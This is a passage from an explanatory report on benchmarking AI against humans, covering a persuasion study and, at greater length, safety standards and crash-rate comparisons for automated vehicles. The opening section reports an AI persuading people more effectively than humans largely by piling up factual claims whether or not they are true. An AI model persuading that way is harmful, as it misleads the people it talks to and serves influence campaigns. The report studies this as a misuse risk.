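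Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average. Because each person had only a limited number of conversations, the analysis pulled each estimate towards the average for that person's group, which could make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary. An analysis without this adjustment also found no convincing evidence that anyone beat the AI.

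The result depends heavily on speed and length. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from making many factual claims, whether or not they are true. The number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

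Both versions are fair comparisons, but the unrestricted version is the one to use for assessing risk, because someone running an influence campaign would have no reason to slow the AI down. The restricted version is better for judging skill at argument, where the evidence supports only parity with elite debaters.

A further experiment measured behaviour as well as opinions. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead is well established, but the ratio of more than three to one is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

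Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All the conversations were typed and between strangers, which may not suit canvassers and debaters who are used to speaking. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

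For misuse, the relevant reference group is the people the user could otherwise have hired to persuade. A fraudster with little money might have hired unskilled people to write messages, so the AI's lead over random crowdworkers reasonably measures what he gains. Governments and well-funded campaigns could already hire professionals, and the earlier studies could not show whether AI would offer them more than a lower price. The results for debaters and canvassers indicate that these users would also gain persuasive power, at least in typed conversations.

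## Human drivers as the legal standard for automated vehicles

Companies can claim that an AI system outperforms people without specifying which people. Lawmakers who want to allow cars without human drivers have to specify, because officials need a standard for deciding which vehicles to approve. The main candidates are the average driver, a careful and competent driver, and a driver who always pays attention.

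### Why the average driver is disputed

The simplest human baseline for driving is crashes per mile driven, a mean that the worst drivers raise. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, notes that "average drivers" include people who are intoxicated, distracted or otherwise impaired, and skilled people who don't always take care. Inexperience matters too. In responses that the department summarised the same day, some organisations and individuals cited evidence that 20% of collisions involve a driver aged 17 to 24. A system could therefore crash less often than the mean and still be more dangerous than most drivers.

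The average also covers the wrong roads and vehicles. National statistics include old cars and icy country lanes, while an automated taxi may operate only in a few cities. Including dangerous roads that the system never uses makes human drivers look worse, but the statistics also miss some crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The department also warns that past problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable.

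The Law Commissions, which review the law in Great Britain, considered three standards for automated vehicles:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use.

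### Careful and competent drivers in British law

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The government can't authorise vehicles under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

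British law already holds human drivers to the standard of a careful and competent driver, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. The standard has no exact definition, and some respondents argued that court decisions on careless and dangerous driving don't provide one. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test, under which a careful and competent driver is one skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner. That would be much stricter than the standard for an ordinary driving licence.

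The British government published ten draft principles in June 2026, most of which describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The tenth requires any comparison with human drivers to use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places and circumstances, so ordinary crash statistics would not meet it.

The draft sets no numerical target, partly because British trials are too small to test one. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. The government would have to authorise the vehicles before it had this evidence.

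Some respondents considered "careful and competent" too low a standard for machines that don't get tired or distracted. Others thought a higher standard would delay vehicles that could already prevent crashes. The government agreed with the second group and also wanted to match international rules. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026 (Department for Transport, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026), and the principles are not yet final. The technology trade body techUK supports the standard but asks for more guidance on how to apply it (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, 2026).

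### The model drivers in United Nations Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation 157 requires systems that keep a car in its lane on highways to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation provides two computer models of such a driver, which regulators can use to judge which crashes a human could have prevented. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) examines both models.

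One situation that the models cover is a cut-in, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. One of them, called here the fixed-delay model, works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if it would reach the other car within two seconds at their current speeds.
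4. Its braking increases over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity.

These numbers determine which crashes count as preventable. Suppose the model is approaching the other car at 10 metres per second. It gets 11.5 metres closer during its reaction time of 1.15 seconds, and another 9.5 metres closer while it brakes to the other car's speed. It therefore avoids a crash if the gap was at least 21 metres when the other car left the centre of its lane.

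One response to the British government gave 1.6 seconds as the reaction time that courts consider reasonable. With that delay, the modelled driver would need a gap of 25.5 metres to avoid a crash. If the gap were 23 metres, the regulation's driver could prevent the crash but the slower driver could not, although both could be called competent and careful.

The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It decelerates at up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution and up to 6 when a collision is imminent.

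Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes that instruments had recorded in volunteers' cars in the United States. They removed each driver's response from the recording and let the models respond instead.

| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crashes in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Usual timing compared with the real driver | Later in 79% of cases | Earlier in 74% of cases |
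| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash. The fixed-delay model failed to prevent three of those, so an automated system could have the same three crashes and still match this "competent and careful" driver. The Fuzzy Safety Model, by contrast, can be too cautious. It once braked for a car two lanes away, and it might classify crashes as preventable that no careful person would have avoided.

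None of the real drivers crashed, because the researchers used only near-crashes. This selection probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events they sampled from were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, so the group was unlikely to be more careful than average. The fixed-delay model's late braking is therefore good evidence that it is a poor stand-in for a careful driver in cut-ins, though the study didn't test other situations.

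In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a broader rule for automated driving, listed as Regulation 185 in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations. The rule also requires systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect about a month after adoption, while the Department for Transport expected early 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, using a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both. This would avoid tying every vehicle to one flawed model, but it could let two manufacturers meet the same requirement using different human standards.

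### Waymo's always attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has its own reference driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) calls it NIEON, for a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Waymo based NIEON's response times on people who were looking at the road when a conflict began.

Unlike the fixed-delay model, NIEON reacts faster when danger develops quickly. Its response time follows a straight line:

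*t* = *a* + *b* × *r*,

where *r* is the time the conflict takes to build up, and *a* and *b* are constants. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the driver responds in 0.7 seconds when a conflict develops in 0.4 seconds, and in 2 seconds when it takes 3 seconds to develop. This addresses a weakness that Olleja and colleagues found in the fixed-delay model, whose three crashes all happened when the other car moved sideways quickly.

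Changing *a* makes the driver react faster or slower in every conflict, which is similar to choosing a different percentile of attentive drivers. Attentive people differ in how fast they react, so "always attentive" doesn't fully specify the standard.

Waymo runs its system and NIEON through the same scenarios and compares how many collisions they have and how many of those would cause injuries. The company designed both the system and the standard, so it has an interest in the result. The scenarios also test only how the system responds when another road user creates the danger. They can't measure whether it prevents conflicts as a careful driver would, for example by slowing down near a school.

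### Waymo's crash rates

Crash rates on real roads include the conflicts that a system causes or prevents. The main comparisons of Waymo's vehicles with human drivers are:

| Miles without a human driver | Human comparison group | Reduction for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Drivers in published crash data | 55% in police-reported crashes, 80% in crashes with reported injuries |
| 25.3 million | All insured drivers | 88% in property-damage claims, 92% in injury claims |
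| 25.3 million | Drivers of recent cars with modern safety features | 86% in property-damage claims, 90% in injury claims |
| 56.7 million | Drivers in published crash data | 85% in serious-injury crashes |

According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the comparison at 7.1 million miles corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. Such corrections can greatly change the result. Suppose Waymo has 2.25 crashes per million miles and police records show 3 for human drivers, a reduction of 25%. If people fail to report 40% of their crashes, their true rate is 5 and the reduction is 55%.

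An earlier version of the insurance study, covering 3.8 million miles, adjusted the human claim rate for postal area. The later version separately compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars. Its figures imply that insured drivers overall had about 12.5 times as many injury claims per mile as Waymo, and drivers of recent cars about ten times as many, so better cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

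The latest result in the table covers driving until January 2025. Waymo has since driven much further, reaching 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. Serious crashes are rare, so even a large reduction can be uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that human rates predict 13 serious crashes and a fleet has two. The reduction is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 98%. With ten times as many miles and crashes, the interval would narrow to between 76% and 91%. These intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human rate, which is itself an estimate.

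Waymo conducted the peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles and supplied data for the insurance study. The insurance evidence is partly protected from a company's influence because it counts liability claims that other people make. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines reports from all companies required to submit them in the United States, but it compares types of crash, not how often crashes happen. It reports results in the same direction as Waymo's, with intersection crashes making up a smaller share of the total. This doesn't show that other companies' vehicles crash less often.

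These studies are good evidence that Waymo's vehicles are safer than average human drivers on the roads they use. They are weaker evidence about careful drivers, because the human comparison groups include careless drivers. The Department for Transport reports that human error contributed to 88% of recorded British collisions in 2020. A driver who avoided all of those collisions would have 88% fewer than average, which is close to Waymo's reductions. Careful drivers still make mistakes and can't prevent everyone else's, so Waymo's vehicles may well be safer than careful drivers too. But the figures come from different countries and count different kinds of crash, so only a direct comparison could establish this.

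### Safer than average but less safe than an attentive driver

A system can be safer than the average driver and more dangerous than an attentive one, as in this invented example:

| | Share of human miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive drivers | 90% | 2 |
| Impaired or distracted drivers | 10% | 20 |
| All human drivers | 100% | 3.8 |
| Automated system | | 3 |

The system has 21% fewer crashes than the average driver but 50% more than an attentive one, so its effect on road safety depends on whose driving it replaces. Over 100 million miles, it would have 300 crashes, which is 80 fewer than a random selection of human driving would have and 100 more than attentive driving would. It makes the roads safer only if impaired or distracted people would have driven more than about 6% of the miles it replaces.

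The case for allowing the system is that it would replace driving as people actually do it, which often falls short of what the law requires. If it replaced a random sample of that driving, it would prevent 80 crashes every 100 million miles, and those crashes would still happen during any wait for a better system. It could prevent many more if people mainly used it when they were drunk or tired.

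The argument against is that the system would expose some people to more danger. Careful drivers who switched to it would crash more often, and passengers who switched from a careful taxi driver would also be in more crashes. Pedestrians could face more risk even if total crashes fell, which is why the British draft principles oppose a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. Some respondents argued that society accepts human errors more readily than machine errors, and that an automated system might make the same mistake consistently.

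The system could meet the British Act's aim of making the roads safer overall if it replaced enough bad driving, but it would not meet the Act's stricter requirement to be as safe as a careful and competent driver. It would therefore be kept off the road even if it would save lives. This makes sense if the government can't control who uses the system. If the government could limit use to people who would otherwise drive while impaired, those drivers would be the relevant reference group for the system's effect on safety, and the case for allowing it would be much stronger.
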